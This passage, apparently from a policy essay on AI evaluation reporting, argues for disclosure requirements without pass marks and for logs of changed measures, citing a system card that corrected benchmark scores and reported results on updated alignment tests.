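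Requiring disclosure without a pass mark reduces that pressure, and raw quantities such as squared errors, losses and counts remain useful when the formulas change. The required fields will still need to change as methods improve. Developers could record these changes in a log like the one in OpenAI (2026)'s system card for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected its health benchmark scores after finding a misconfiguration. It also noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. If a developer reports both the old and new measures for one release, readers can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the measure.
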